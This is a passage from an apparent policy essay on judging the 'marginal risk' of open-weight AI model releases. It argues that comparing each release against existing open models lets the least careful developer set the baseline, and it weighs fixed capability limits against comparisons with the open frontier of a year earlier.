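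This argument is strong for the eleventh developer but weaker for the ten before it. Each of those ten added some risk and could have prevented that increase, at least for a time. Even the eleventh release might add risk if the model is cheaper to run, easier to retrain or less prone to errors. An attacker could also use a second model to check the first one's answers. A developer claiming no marginal risk should therefore show that its model is a close substitute in these respects as well as in its scores.

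The moving baseline also gives the least careful developer the most influence. Özcan and colleagues note that the industry has no common standard for open releases, so one company can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous. Other developers can then match that model and report no marginal risk. Reflection AI's definition of Limited sets no upper limit on capability, so a model that could guide a novice through an entire attack might still qualify if a similar one were already available. OpenAI's clause on adjusting its safeguards lets other developers' releases influence closed models in a similar way, but with some conditions.

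The moving baseline is the right one for judging whether one company's release will make the world more dangerous. But the resulting rating doesn't measure how dangerous open models have become, and a long list of Limited ratings could easily mislead a government or the public about that.

OpenAI in effect used two tests for gpt-oss. It compared the model with existing open models, and it checked that the model fell below a capability limit set independently of them. Such a limit is most useful just before the first open model crosses it, when a developer can still keep the capability out of circulation by withholding its model. After that, either the limit blocks releases that would add nothing to what is already available, or developers ignore it. Several developers would also have to be bound by the limit, since one company's restraint achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar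 model a month later.

Each model could also be compared with the best open models of a year earlier. In the invented example, if developers published four models a year, the second would bring the total rise to three points, exceeding the limit of two. The open frontier could then rise by at most two points a year, however many companies released models. The first release would still count against the second developer, but only for a year, and the second developer could wait. By then defenders would have had a year to prepare, though attackers would have had the first model for just as long.
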